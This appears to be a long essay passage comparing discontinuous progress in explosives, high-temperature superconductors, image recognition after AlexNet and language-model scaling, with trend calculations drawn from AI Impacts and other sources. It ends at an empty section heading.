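People often cite nuclear weapons as an example of discontinuous progress, including in arguments about AI. By Grace's figures, explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 times the power of TNT per unit weight over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons then reached about 4,500. The earlier pace was one doubling every 500 years, at which the roughly eleven doublings from 2 to 4,500 would take some 5,600 years. With more detailed data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives a discontinuity of about 7,000 years. Other assumptions about the trend give more than 3,000.

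AI Impacts attributes the jump in explosive power to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, which would have produced a large jump whenever people first used nuclear energy, rather than to the threshold in the chain reaction. The threshold does help explain why no weak nuclear explosives came first, since every bomb needs more than a critical mass and engineers could not start with a few grams and work up. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that timing also played a part, because people discovered that a bomb was possible only after it was already worth building.

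The cost of explosive power shows no such jump. In 2014 dollars, the explosive power of a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 from TNT and $5,600 from ammonium nitrate in 1920. A plutonium bomb of the Nagasaki type cost about $335 million to make and yielded about 20,000 tons, or $16,800 a ton. Spreading the whole cost of the project over the nine bombs built by 1946 raises that to $111,000 a ton. The bombs had thousands of times more explosive power per kilogram than the chemical explosives, but also cost thousands of times more per kilogram.

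This evidence is thin. The cost of a single bomb comes from an anecdote, and the conventional prices cover only the explosive material. Two prices from 1920 don't establish a trend, so nobody can calculate a discontinuity from them. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* raises one possible explanation for the contrast, which is that people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most and find many small ones, so progress on that measure stays smooth. Armies cared more about cost than about power per weight. Nuclear weapons became cheap later, with a 2013 American plan implying roughly $400 a ton.

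### Who had the idea but no bomb

In 1941 Britain had the best analysis of the bomb but could not build one. German bombing and a shortage of money made large separation plants impractical there, so the British sent the MAUD reports to Washington and came to rely on American industry.

Germany is a less clear case. A report to the German army in spring 1942 put the critical mass between 10 and 100 kilograms, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016). But Werner Heisenberg, the project's best-known physicist, gave figures that ranged from ten kilograms to several tons. When he heard about Hiroshima, he doubted that the Americans could have obtained two tons of uranium-235. Wellerstein argues that Heisenberg's grasp of the physics matters much less than the fact that Germany never came close to industrial production.

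An earlier discovery of fission would probably have brought the bomb forward, though perhaps not by the full four years. Pearson thinks the war might have turned nuclear sooner. But one of the bomb's ingredients was a government willing to pay for it, and in the summer of 1939 the US Navy told Szilard that it could hardly fund such research. A peacetime government in 1936 might have been no more willing to fund it.

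It is harder to imagine physicists having the ingredients early, since nobody would have built a separation plant without knowing about fission. If they had somehow had a few grams of pure uranium-235 in 1935, they would probably have discovered fission quickly, because uranium-235 splits much more often than ordinary uranium. The bomb was insight-limited until the end of 1938. Governments then spent until about 1941 deciding whether to believe the physicists, and from that point the bomb was ingredient-limited.

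No one could have predicted the atomic bombs of 1945 from past trends in explosives. Readers of physics journals could learn more than six years beforehand that a chain reaction might be possible, but later signs of a bomb, such as the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford, were secret.

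## High-temperature superconductors since 1986

High-temperature superconductors, like the atomic bomb, depended on a discovery. The bomb still needed factories after its discovery came in 1938, but once people knew which superconductors to make, they needed only a furnace, some ordinary chemicals and a cold liquid. Of the historical cases, this one comes closest to being limited only by a missing idea. Progress was very fast for seven years after the discovery, then almost stopped for the next thirty-three.

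### Superconductivity before 1986

Ordinary metals resist electric current, which wastes some of the energy as heat. In 1911 the Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes found that mercury loses all resistance below 4.2 kelvin (K). A kelvin is the same size as a Celsius degree, but the scale starts at absolute zero, −273.15 °C, so room temperature is roughly 293 K. A material that loses all resistance when cooled is a superconductor, and the temperature at which this happens is its critical temperature. Superconductors also expel magnetic fields (the Meissner effect), which is why a magnet can float above them.

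The record superconducting transition temperature rose slowly for decades. Niobium nitride reached 16 K in 1941 and a niobium–germanium alloy reached about 23 K in 1973, and the record stayed there for thirteen years. All these materials had to be cooled with liquid helium or liquid hydrogen. Liquid nitrogen is much cheaper and easier to handle, but it boils at 77 K, which was too warm for any of them.

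In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained how superconductivity works. An electron moving through a crystal pulls the nearby atoms slightly towards it, and this distortion attracts a second electron. The electrons form pairs, and the pairs flow without resistance. In its simplest form, their theory (known as BCS, from their initials) gives the critical temperature as

Tc ≈ 1.13 × θ × e^(−1/λ)

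Here θ, usually a few hundred kelvin, reflects how fast the atoms vibrate. The coupling λ is the number of electron states available for pairing multiplied by the strength of the attraction. With θ at 300 K, raising λ from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the transition temperature from about 12 K to about 28 K.

Physicists took the theory to rule out superconductivity much above 30 K. The formula itself sets no such limit, since a larger coupling λ always gives a higher critical temperature. The limit came from a judgement about real materials. Ching-Wu Chu of the University of Houston, quoted by Riordon in *Superconductivity at 93K in a New Mixed-Phase Y-Ba-Cu-O Compound System*, recalls that most of the field attributed it to "lattice instabilities", meaning that if the coupling grew too strong, the atoms would rearrange themselves before the critical temperature could rise further. This did happen in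 some materials.

### The search among oxides

Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller worked at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, which had studied insulating oxides for more than two decades. In their Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-Type Oxides* (1987), they say that an outsider following the record would naturally have given up on alloys, whose highest superconducting temperature had not risen since 1973. Two oxides had meanwhile reached 13 K despite having few free electrons. According to the BCS formula, this was possible only if the attraction between the electrons was unusually strong.

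Bednorz and Müller looked for oxides with an even stronger attraction between electrons. Some metal ions, including certain forms of nickel, iron and copper, distort the cage of oxygen atoms around them. They thought that an electron moving through such a crystal might carry its distortion along, which would couple it strongly to the atoms. They began with a lanthanum nickel oxide in late summer 1983 and varied it for two years without finding superconductivity. Bednorz shared another group's equipment and took measurements late in the evening. By 1985 they were wondering whether the approach was a dead end.

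In late 1985 Bednorz read a paper by three French chemists, Claude Michel, L. Er-Rakho and Bernard Raveau, on an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper. They were interested in it as a catalyst and had measured its conductivity only down to 173 K. Bednorz made a series of samples within a day but did not measure them until mid-January 1986, after a visit from IBM's research director and a long holiday. At 11 K the resistance suddenly fell by half. Within two weeks, he and Müller had changed the composition and heat treatment so that the drop began at 35 K.

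They were also lucky. The compound they were trying to make turned out not to superconduct, but their method produced a mixture that also contained a layered copper oxide that did.

Chemists had been making such compounds for years. Golovashkin (1987), in *High-temperature superconducting ceramics (review of experimental results)*, writes that a Moscow institute made lanthanum copper oxides containing barium, strontium and calcium in 1979 and found that they conducted like metals. The strontium version later proved to superconduct at about 40 K. A Bordeaux group had worked on layered copper oxides in 1973. According to Bednorz and Müller, both groups were interested in catalysis, and neither looked for superconductivity. Golovashkin thinks the discovery "could have happened ten years earlier" and attributes the delay to a psychological barrier.

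He made his estimate in hindsight, but the Moscow samples are unusually direct evidence of what happens when people have the ingredients without the idea. The researchers there had the finished material, and nothing came of it for seven years.

Researchers outside Zurich had also thought of searching among oxides. Chu recalls agreeing with Bernd Matthias, a leading figure in the search for new superconductors who died in 1980, that the field's future lay in oxides of this general type. Physicists at Kagoshima University in Japan had reported superconductivity at up to 44.5 K in oxygen-rich films before Bednorz and Müller published. Their report raised little enthusiasm, because nobody could explain how so much aluminium had got into the films. Physicists also had reason to be wary, because there had been many irreproducible claims of high critical temperatures. The title of Bednorz and Müller's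 own first paper began with the word "Possible", and audiences at their early talks were sceptical even after they had demonstrated the Meissner effect.

### From 35 K to 93 K

The scepticism ended in November 1986, when a group at the University of Tokyo confirmed the result and Chu wrote that he had too. Chu then put the material under pressure, which raised its critical temperature to almost 50 K. This suggested replacing lanthanum with yttrium, whose smaller ions would in effect compress the crystal without external pressure.

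On 27 January 1987 Chu's former student Maw-Kuen Wu and two graduate students, Jim Ashburn and T. J. Torng, tested an oxide of yttrium, barium and copper at the University of Alabama in Huntsville. It became superconducting at 93 K. Their equipment was poorly suited to the measurement, because low-temperature laboratories seldom calibrated their thermometers above 25 K, as Chu told Riordon. They checked the result by replacing the liquid helium with liquid nitrogen, then made a second sample, which also superconducted. The paper appeared about a month later.

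Dozens of other groups repeated the experiment and needed only days to isolate the superconducting compound from the mixture. According to the Nobel Prize announcement, hundreds of laboratories were soon working on similar materials, and groups in the United States, China, Japan and Europe passed 90 K within the first few months of 1987. Thousands of physicists crowded into a meeting in New York that March, which the press called "the Woodstock of Physics".

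Rivals could move so fast because the recipe was simple. Golovashkin describes mixing powdered oxides and carbonates, heating them in air to about 1,000 °C, grinding the result, pressing it into pellets and heating it again. A recipe from the University of Bristol calls for yttrium oxide, barium carbonate, copper oxide, heat-resistant labware, a supply of oxygen, and a laboratory furnace or a converted pottery kiln. Testing the product takes liquid nitrogen and a magnet. Johnston recounts in *A little bit of high-Tc history* that Paul Grant, an IBM physicist, wrote a 1987 magazine article about how his daughter's high-school class made the compound and floated a magnet over it.

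The recipe may have been hard to find even though it is easy to follow, because the results depended on the temperature and length of heating. Baking the lanthanum compound at 500–600 °C instead of about 950 °C, for example, gave much lower critical temperatures. But a written recipe can specify the temperature and time, so a physicist who had received the yttrium recipe in 1977 could almost certainly have confirmed within weeks that it worked. The discovery was therefore insight-limited for at least ten years. How much longer is harder to say, because it depends on when chemists could buy sufficiently pure lanthanum and yttrium, which are difficult to separate from similar elements.

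### The size of the jump

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* takes its records from a chart in Cambridge University teaching materials, most of which it checked against other sources. It finds four discontinuities of ten years or more up to 1993:

| Year | Material | Critical temperature | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Niobium nitride | 16 K | 14 years |
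| 1986 | Lanthanum barium copper oxide | 35 K | 26 years |
| 1987 | Yttrium barium copper oxide | 93 K | 140 years |
| 1987 | Bismuth calcium strontium copper oxide | 105 K | 10 years |

The record had risen by about 0.31 K a year from 1911 to 1973, and thirteen years had passed since then. The 35 K material was therefore about 26 years early:

(35 − 23) ÷ 0.31 − 13 ≈ 26

Including that material in the old trend raises the pace to 0.41 K a year. The yttrium compound came one year later:

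(93 − 35) ÷ 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140

The more important discovery therefore produced the smaller jump. Bednorz and Müller found the new family of materials, and the yttrium compound was a variation on theirs. If the yttrium compound had come first, the same method would have given a single discontinuity of about 210 years. Grace guesses that the least surprising copper oxide came first because many unsurprising ones exist, and a material becomes famous only if people find it before the more exciting ones.

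The pace also rose, from 0.41 K a year to 5.7 K a year. Grace sees this as a case of a new technology bringing both a jump and a new rate of progress, and notes that it followed a major revision of basic science, as nuclear weapons did. The old trend showed no sign of the jump. Someone watching the field closely would have had about a year's notice of the 93 K result from the first signal in Zurich, but only about two months' notice from Tokyo's confirmation.

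### The record stalls

The record at normal pressure passed 120 K by 1988. A copper oxide containing mercury raised it to 133 K in 1993, where it stayed for more than thirty years. Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues then raised it to 151 K (*Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, 2026). Chu was one of the senior researchers on that work.

Deng and colleagues used the same mercury compound that had set the record in 1993. Physicists had known since 1994 that squeezing it raised its critical temperature, to as much as 164 K, but the gain normally disappeared when the pressure was released. The team squeezed tiny crystals between diamonds at 10–30 gigapascals (GPa), roughly 100,000 to 300,000 times atmospheric pressure, cooled them to 4.2 K and released the pressure suddenly. Part of the gain remained, probably because the sudden release left strain or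 defects in the crystal. The remaining gain is fragile, and warming one sample to room temperature cut its critical temperature from 147 K to 143 K. Another sample showed a sharp drop in resistance at 172 K, which the team could not reproduce.

The gain of 18 K in 33 years is about 0.55 K a year, close to the pace before 1986. If the record had kept rising by 5.7 K a year after 1993, it would have reached 321 K (48 °C) by 2026. Such a temperature did not seem absurd in 1987. Golovashkin's review mentions reports of superconductivity at 230–250 K and even at room temperature, but no superconductor has come near those temperatures at normal pressure since.

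The simplest explanation is that the discovery opened up one family of materials, and hundreds of laboratories soon tried most of the easy variations. They replaced one metal with another, changed the amount of oxygen and stacked more copper-oxide layers. After an insight produces a burst of progress like this, a field can still need another insight to go further. Wu told Riordon that he suspected further large leaps would need a different, unknown class of materials.

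Other families have appeared, but none superconducts at higher temperatures than the copper oxides at normal pressure. In 2023, researchers found a nickel oxide that superconducts at about 80 K under pressure, which made nickel oxides the third high-temperature family after copper and iron compounds. Zhu (2026), in *镍氧化物超导转变温度突破100 K*, reports 100.5 K, also under high pressure. Bednorz and Müller had started their search in 1983 with a lanthanum nickel oxide. The 2023 compound contains the same three elements in different proportions, but it needs such high pressure that they might have missed its superconductivity even if they had made it.

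A good theory might have helped guide the search, but physicists still disagree about how copper oxides superconduct. Experiments in 1987 established that the electrons form pairs; what binds them is less clear. In BCS theory, the attraction comes from vibrating atoms, and heavier atoms vibrate more slowly. If oxygen vibrations alone were responsible, replacing ordinary oxygen with oxygen-18 in the yttrium compound should lower its critical temperature by about 5 K. One early experiment found no change, and a more accurate one found a change of only 0.3–0.5 K. Many physicists suspect that magnetism is mainly responsible, but they have not agreed on the details.

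*Researchers closing the gaps on high-temperature superconductors* (McRae, 2026) describes experimental evidence of two competing quantum states in copper oxides. The evidence suggests that the pseudogap, a partial loss of available electron energies that appears above the critical temperature, may not promote superconductivity as some had thought. So the insight of 1986 was mainly a recipe and a good class of materials to search. Bednorz and Müller chose copper oxides with the help of a theory about distorted crystals, but physicists have still not established that this theory explains why the materials superconduct.

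### Hydrides, where calculation came first

The superconductors that work at the highest known temperatures are hydrogen-rich compounds called hydrides, held under extreme pressure. Lanthanum hydride with ten hydrogen atoms per lanthanum atom superconducts at up to 260 K (−13 °C) at 190 GPa. Experimenters reported this in 2019, two years after theorists calculated that the compound should superconduct near room temperature at about that pressure.

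Calculations could guide experiments on hydrides because they appear to follow the older BCS theory. Hydrogen atoms are the lightest, so they vibrate fast, which makes θ in the BCS formula large. Müller had first learned from Toni Schneider and Erich Stoll's 1971 calculations on metallic hydrogen that critical temperatures around 100 K might be possible. The hydrogen would have needed a pressure of 200–300 GPa, so Müller and Schneider considered packing hydrogen into an oxide instead, but concluded that they could not reach the necessary density.

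Hydrides were therefore closer to ingredient-limited. For almost fifty years physicists knew roughly what they wanted, but they lacked the equipment to make and measure samples at such pressures and the computing power to work out which compounds would be stable. Pressure is still the obstacle to using them, since 190 GPa is comparable to the pressure in the Earth's outer core.

Researchers are now using similar calculations to look for superconductors that work at normal pressure. A 2025 study combined these calculations with machine learning to estimate the maximum critical temperature of BCS superconductors at that pressure (Centro de Física de Materiales, *What is the maximum critical temperature of conventional superconductors at ambient pressure?*). In 2026 physicists used machine learning to find two new superconductors, according to Aalto University's *Researchers identify new superconductors,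 unlocking process that could yield thousands more* (2026). Such searches are harder for copper oxides because there is no agreed theory for calculating their critical temperatures.

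## Image recognition and the 2012 ImageNet result

Image recognition was nearly the opposite of the copper oxide case, in which chemists had been making the materials for years before anyone thought to test them for superconductivity. Researchers had most of the ideas they needed by 1990, but too few labelled photographs and too little computing power to show what those ideas could do. They had enough of both by about 2010, and in 2012 a neural network won the field's main contest by almost ten percentage points. More data and computing power may not fully explain the win, because the losing teams had the same photographs and could have bought the same computers.

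### The contest

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs from the web. Its makers paid people online to sort them into more than 20,000 categories. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released it in 2009, and an annual contest began the next year, using about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The best-known earlier contest had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 photographs (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Each program made five guesses about every test photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

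The winners of the ImageNet contest had a top-5 error of 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, and got 16.4 per cent. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, got 26.2 per cent. AlexNet reached 15.3 per cent when the team also trained it on ImageNet photographs from outside the contest.

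The other leading programs first summarised each photograph using hand-designed features, such as the pattern of edges around a point. A fairly simple classifier then learned to sort the summaries. AlexNet learned directly from the pixels. It had eight layers and 60 million adjustable numbers, and it trained for five to six days on two graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations at once.

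### Which parts were available in 1998

The reference list in Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) dates most of the parts:

| Part | What it does | When it appeared | Available in 1998? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Works out how much each adjustable number contributed to the error | 1970s, popular from the 1980s | Yes |
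| Convolutional network | Applies the same small pattern detectors all over an image | 1980, trained by backpropagation by 1989 | Yes |
| Rectified units | Output x if it is positive and 0 otherwise, which speeds up training | 2010 | No, but the idea fits on one line |
| Dropout | Switches off half the units at random during training, to stop the network memorising examples | 2012 | No, but easy to write down |
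| Fast graphics processors | Make training affordable | 2006–2011 | No |
| 1.2 million labelled photographs | Provide enough examples for a large network | 2009–2010 | No |

Suppose somebody had given a good laboratory the complete recipe in 1998. According to *A brief history of AI* (2021), convolutional networks ran four times faster on graphics processors than on ordinary ones in 2006 and sixty times faster in 2011. Without graphics processors, AlexNet's five and a half days would therefore have been about 330. If ordinary chips doubled in speed every two years, those of 1998 were about 128 times slower than those of 2012:

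5.5 × 60 × 128 ≈ 42,000 days ≈ 116 years

This figure is rough, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of a hundred to change the conclusion. Only a large supercomputer could have finished in a reasonable time. The photographs were missing too. ImageNet got many of its photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr and its labellers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and neither service existed in 1998.

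Rectified units and dropout would still have been useful on small problems. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) describes an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and more than halved its errors by adding modern methods, including these two, without more data. A laboratory with these methods in 1998 could probably have built a better postcode reader, but it could not have built a system that recognised a thousand kinds of object.

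The photographs and the processors would each have been of little use without the other. Training on the photographs without the processors would have taken the laboratory a century, and without the photographs a large network would have memorised the few examples available. With both, a network built from the ideas of 1998 would have been weaker than AlexNet, but it might still have beaten hand-designed features, and people working with it might soon have found the tricks it lacked.

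Moving the recipe back only ten years, to 2002, gives the same result because neither ingredient existed then, so AlexNet was ingredient-limited on the ten-year test.

### How much the new ideas added

According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), AlexNet was simply a larger version of LeNet, a digit-reading network of the 1990s, with rectified units in place of older ones. Krizhevsky and his colleagues measured what some of the other parts contributed by training networks without them (ablation). One addition, which damped a unit's output when its neighbours were very active, cut the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points. Another, which had the network summarise overlapping regions, cut it by 0.3. Together they account for 1.5 points of AlexNet's 9.8-point lead.

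Network size and averaging mattered at least as much. Doubling the number of pattern detectors in most layers, which required the second graphics processor, cut the error by 1.2 percentage points. Averaging the predictions of five similar networks cut it from 18.2 per cent to 16.4. Removing any of the middle layers raised the top-1 error, which counts only the network's first guess, by about two points.

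These figures don't cover the techniques that mattered most. The team ranked rectified units first among the network's unusual features because they made a test network learn six times faster on a smaller set of images. Experiments with such a large network would have been impractical with older units. The paper reports that without dropout the network memorised its training examples to a substantial degree, but it gives no error rate for that case. The team also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs, without which it would have had to use a much smaller network.

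The new ideas were small, but at least two were probably necessary at the time. Hinton's group had published dropout only a few months before the contest, so someone who tried to train the same network in 2010 might have got a noticeably worse result.

### A jump of three to six years

AlexNet is not a substantial discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard of ten years. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* uses the contest results from 2010 and 2011 as the past trend. The error had fallen by 2.4 points in a year, so the jump was about three years:

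(25.8 − 16.4) ÷ 2.4 − 1 ≈ 3

A straight-line trend is unreliable here, because cutting the error rate from 50 to 49 per cent is easier than cutting it from 2 to 1 per cent. Using the logarithm of the error gives four years, and using its reciprocal gives six.

To researchers at the time, hand-designed features seemed to have stopped improving. The three best losing teams in 2012 finished within a point of one another, and all did slightly worse than the 2011 winner. Among methods using hand-designed features, the best error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 26.2 per cent in 2012, or one point a year. At that rate, AlexNet's lead of 9.8 points equalled almost ten years of progress.

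Both calculations are reasonable, and the gap between them shows how little a two-year baseline can establish. Two points always lie on a straight line, so they don't show how far results usually stray from it. If the 2011 winner's error had been 27.4 per cent, the first method would have given a discontinuity of about 13 years. The test also changed in 2011, when the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories, partly to remove some that were poorly suited to a new task. That probably didn't distort the result much, because the improvement was similar on the original 2010 photographs, where the best published error before AlexNet was 25.7 per cent and AlexNet's was 17.0.

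### What the losing teams lacked

By my count of the results that Russakovsky and colleagues list, nine teams in the 2013 contest beat AlexNet's 2012 error rate of 16.4 per cent. A team from Oxford cut its error rate from 27.0 per cent to 15.2 in a year, and one from Amsterdam went from 29.6 to 14.3. The Amsterdam team had already trained an entry on a graphics processor in 2011. These groups had the photographs and access to the hardware in 2012. By the next contest they also had a published method, free code and proof that the method worked.

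On one reading, then, the missing ingredient was the conviction that a large network would work if it had enough data, which counts as an insight because it could be written down in a sentence. Many vision researchers believed instead that people had to design a vision system by hand. In a prologue to a 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and his colleagues recall that the leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, because it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. According to *Ten Years after ImageNet* (2022), convolutional networks had lost out to methods with more theory behind them.

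Conviction also helped produce the ingredients. Li worked on ImageNet for more than two years despite negative feedback, straining her research budget and her students' patience, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," she said later. If more people had shared her belief in data, somebody might have built such a dataset sooner.

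But the doubters had evidence. According to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), other methods often beat neural networks between the early 1990s and 2012, and the specialized chips of the 1990s were too weak for deep convolutional networks with many parameters. LeCun and others had argued for neural networks for years, much as Ida Noddack had published the idea of fission four years before physicists had a reason to believe it. A demonstration finally persuaded people, and it needed the photographs and the processors.

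Someone convinced in 2006 that the approach would work could perhaps have collected the photographs while graphics processors were becoming easier to program, and had the result by 2009 or 2010. The same conviction would not have helped much in 1998. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argues that a lack of computing power would have held neural networks back even if the data had come earlier. Progress was therefore ingredient-limited until about 2009 and insight-limited for at most three years after that. Krizhevsky and his colleagues gave much of the credit to the pioneers of convolutional networks, but called ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient". The entrepreneur Alexander Wissner-Gross has argued that AI breakthroughs follow datasets more closely than algorithms.

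### Better algorithms after 2012

The winning error rate fell to 11.7 per cent in 2013, 6.7 in 2014 and 3.57 in 2015. A trained person gets about 5 per cent wrong, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The classification contest ended in 2017, with the error rate at 2.25 per cent. Networks were getting larger and better designed at the same time, so the scores alone can't show how much of the improvement came from new ideas.

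Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, held performance fixed instead. They retrained well-known networks, mostly from public code, until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, and calculated the training compute this took. Training compute is the number of operations per photograph, times the number of photographs, times the number of passes through them. EfficientNet (2019) needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as much arithmetic per pass, so it needed 44 times less training compute. The compute required had halved every 16 months. Over the same seven years, chips improving at the pace of Moore's law would have cut costs by a factor of 11.

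The 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's makers had stopped training after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, when it had nearly reached its final accuracy. Hernandez and Brown think 44 is more likely to be too low than too high, because the measurement starts with AlexNet and leaves out its advantage over earlier methods. That advantage couldn't be included because nobody had trained an earlier system to the same accuracy. They suggest, without having measured it, that the gain when an ability first appears may be a hundredfold or more, which would make the AlexNet recipe a bigger gain than seven years of later improvements.

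Erdil and Besiroglu tried to separate algorithms, compute and data using the published results of more than a hundred networks. In their model, accuracy is the product of two S-shaped curves, one for "effective" compute and one for "effective" data, so a shortage of either holds a network back. They fitted the compute part as

0.889 + 0.159 × (years since 2012) + 0.154 × ln(training compute ÷ AlexNet's)

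The middle term stands for better algorithms, because it raises accuracy over time even when compute does not change. A year adds 0.159, and doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or about 0.107. A year of better algorithms is therefore equivalent to about one and a half doublings of compute, or one every eight months. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave an average of nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months, which includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. The matching time term for data was too small to distinguish from zero, so new algorithms mainly made better use of compute.

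Erdil and Besiroglu's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022) estimates how much algorithms, compute and data each contributed to improvements in accuracy. They replaced an old network's date (a proxy for its algorithms), compute and data with a newer one's, one at a time, and calculated the change in accuracy. The result depends on the order of replacement, so they averaged over all six possible orders, a method known as Shapley values. AlexNet and ResNet-50, a network from 2015, used the same data, and algorithms account for 65 per cent of the improvement between them and compute for 35 per cent. In comparisons between later networks, algorithms mostly account for 25 to 35 per cent. The paper puts the overall split at roughly 45 per cent compute, 45 per cent algorithms and 10 per cent data.

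The model assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate, so it cannot show whether the gains came from a few big ideas or many small ones. Hernandez and Brown's series is more useful for that. Its largest single step is GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, which needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet. Each later record improved on the previous one by a factor of less than three. Hernandez and Brown credit the total gain to several ideas, including sparser connections, a way of keeping signals in a steady range between layers, and shortcuts that let signals skip layers.

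## Language models, the transformer and scaling

After AlexNet, no single new design in image recognition cut the training compute needed for a given accuracy by more than a factor of 4.3. Language models had one much larger step, the transformer, a network design introduced in 2017. Its advantage over the design it replaced grows as developers use more compute, so it is hard to credit the progress since 2017 to an idea or an ingredient alone.

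### From the LSTM to the transformer

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text. Tokens are words or parts of words, and a typical vocabulary has about 50,000 of them. At each position the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To write, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Any existing text shows which token came next, so developers could train on the web's text without the paid labellers that ImageNet needed.

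Developers measure the error as a loss. The loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token, and the model's loss is the average over many tokens. A network that guessed evenly among 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. A loss of 5.3 means that the correct token typically got a probability of about 1 in 200, and a loss of 4.4 means about 1 in 80.

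Until 2017 the usual design was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a memory, a fixed-length list of numbers. At each token it calculates three sets of numbers between 0 and 1, called gates, that control how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new token to add, and how much of the memory to use for the next prediction.

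The design has two weaknesses. Anything useful from an early word has to stay in the memory through every later step. Each step also needs the result of the one before, so even a graphics processor has to process a text one token at a time.

In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio improved translation programs with attention, a method that lets a network draw directly on any word of the source sentence. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues removed the step-by-step memory and relied on attention instead.

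A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers and adds a signal for its position, since attention by itself ignores word order. From each list it calculates three more, called the query, the key and the value, using multipliers that training has set. To update a token, the network compares its query with the key of every token so far. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the lists' length, which keeps the scores moderate. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

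weight = e^score ÷ (sum of e^score over all the tokens so far)

The result is the average of the tokens' values, weighted by these weights. Suppose the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet", and the next word should agree with "keys". If "keys" scores 3, "cabinet" 1 and "the" 0, and we ignore the other words, their weights are about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The prediction then depends mostly on "keys", however many words separate it from the next word.

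A transformer does this several times in parallel with different multipliers, and a small ordinary network then processes each token separately. This block repeats many times before the last layer produces the probabilities. During training, the network can work on every position of a text at once, which suits graphics processors. However, doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons.

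Vaswani and colleagues tested the design mainly on translation. By the end of 2018, OpenAI and Google had both trained influential language models with it. Rivals therefore had no trouble adopting the design, and the amount of compute they could use increasingly set them apart in the following years.

### Scaling laws and the Chinchilla correction

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it. For language models, loss falls as a power of training compute C:

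loss = floor + A × C^(−α)

The floor is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A and α are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. If α is 0.093, ten times more compute cuts the loss above the floor by 19 per cent, because 10^(−0.093) is about 0.81. The value of α varies with the data and how the text is divided into tokens. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses one well-known fit, with an α of about 0.154, to calculate that halving the error takes about 90 times more compute. The paper links the regular relationship between compute and loss to companies' exponentially growing spending on compute, since a company could estimate what a larger model would achieve.

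The law assumes that developers use their compute well. Training takes about six operations for each adjustable number in the network and each token of text, so

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable numbers (parameters) and D the number of tokens. The same compute can pay for a large network trained on little text or a smaller one trained on more. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any increase into size. Under its rule, ten times more compute meant a network about 5.4 times larger and only 1.9 times more text. In 2022 a team at DeepMind led by Jordan Hoffmann found that size and text should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. People call this the Chinchilla result, after the model the team trained to show it.

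The DeepMind team fitted the loss as

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

A network that is too small makes the second term large, and too little text makes the third term large. With 10^23 operations, the two rules give very different models:

| Rule | Parameters | Tokens of text | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 220 billion | 75 billion | 0.427 |
| 2022 | 15 billion | 1.1 trillion | 0.315 |

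The 2022 split could match the loss of the 2020 split with about a seventh of the compute. This factor is the compute-equivalent gain, which measures how many times less compute a better method needs for the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) derives a closed formula that puts the gain from the correction at about 1.2 at 10^20 operations, 3.4 at 10^22 and 7.3 at 10^23. The correction is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its gain grows with the amount of compute, while a scale-independent method saves the same factor at every scale.

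This helps explain why the mistake lasted two years. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and that finding it meant paying for a series of large runs. Later studies, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, traced the 2020 error partly to small test models. The correction can be stated in one sentence, but researchers needed a lot of compute to discover it.

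### The 22,000-fold estimate

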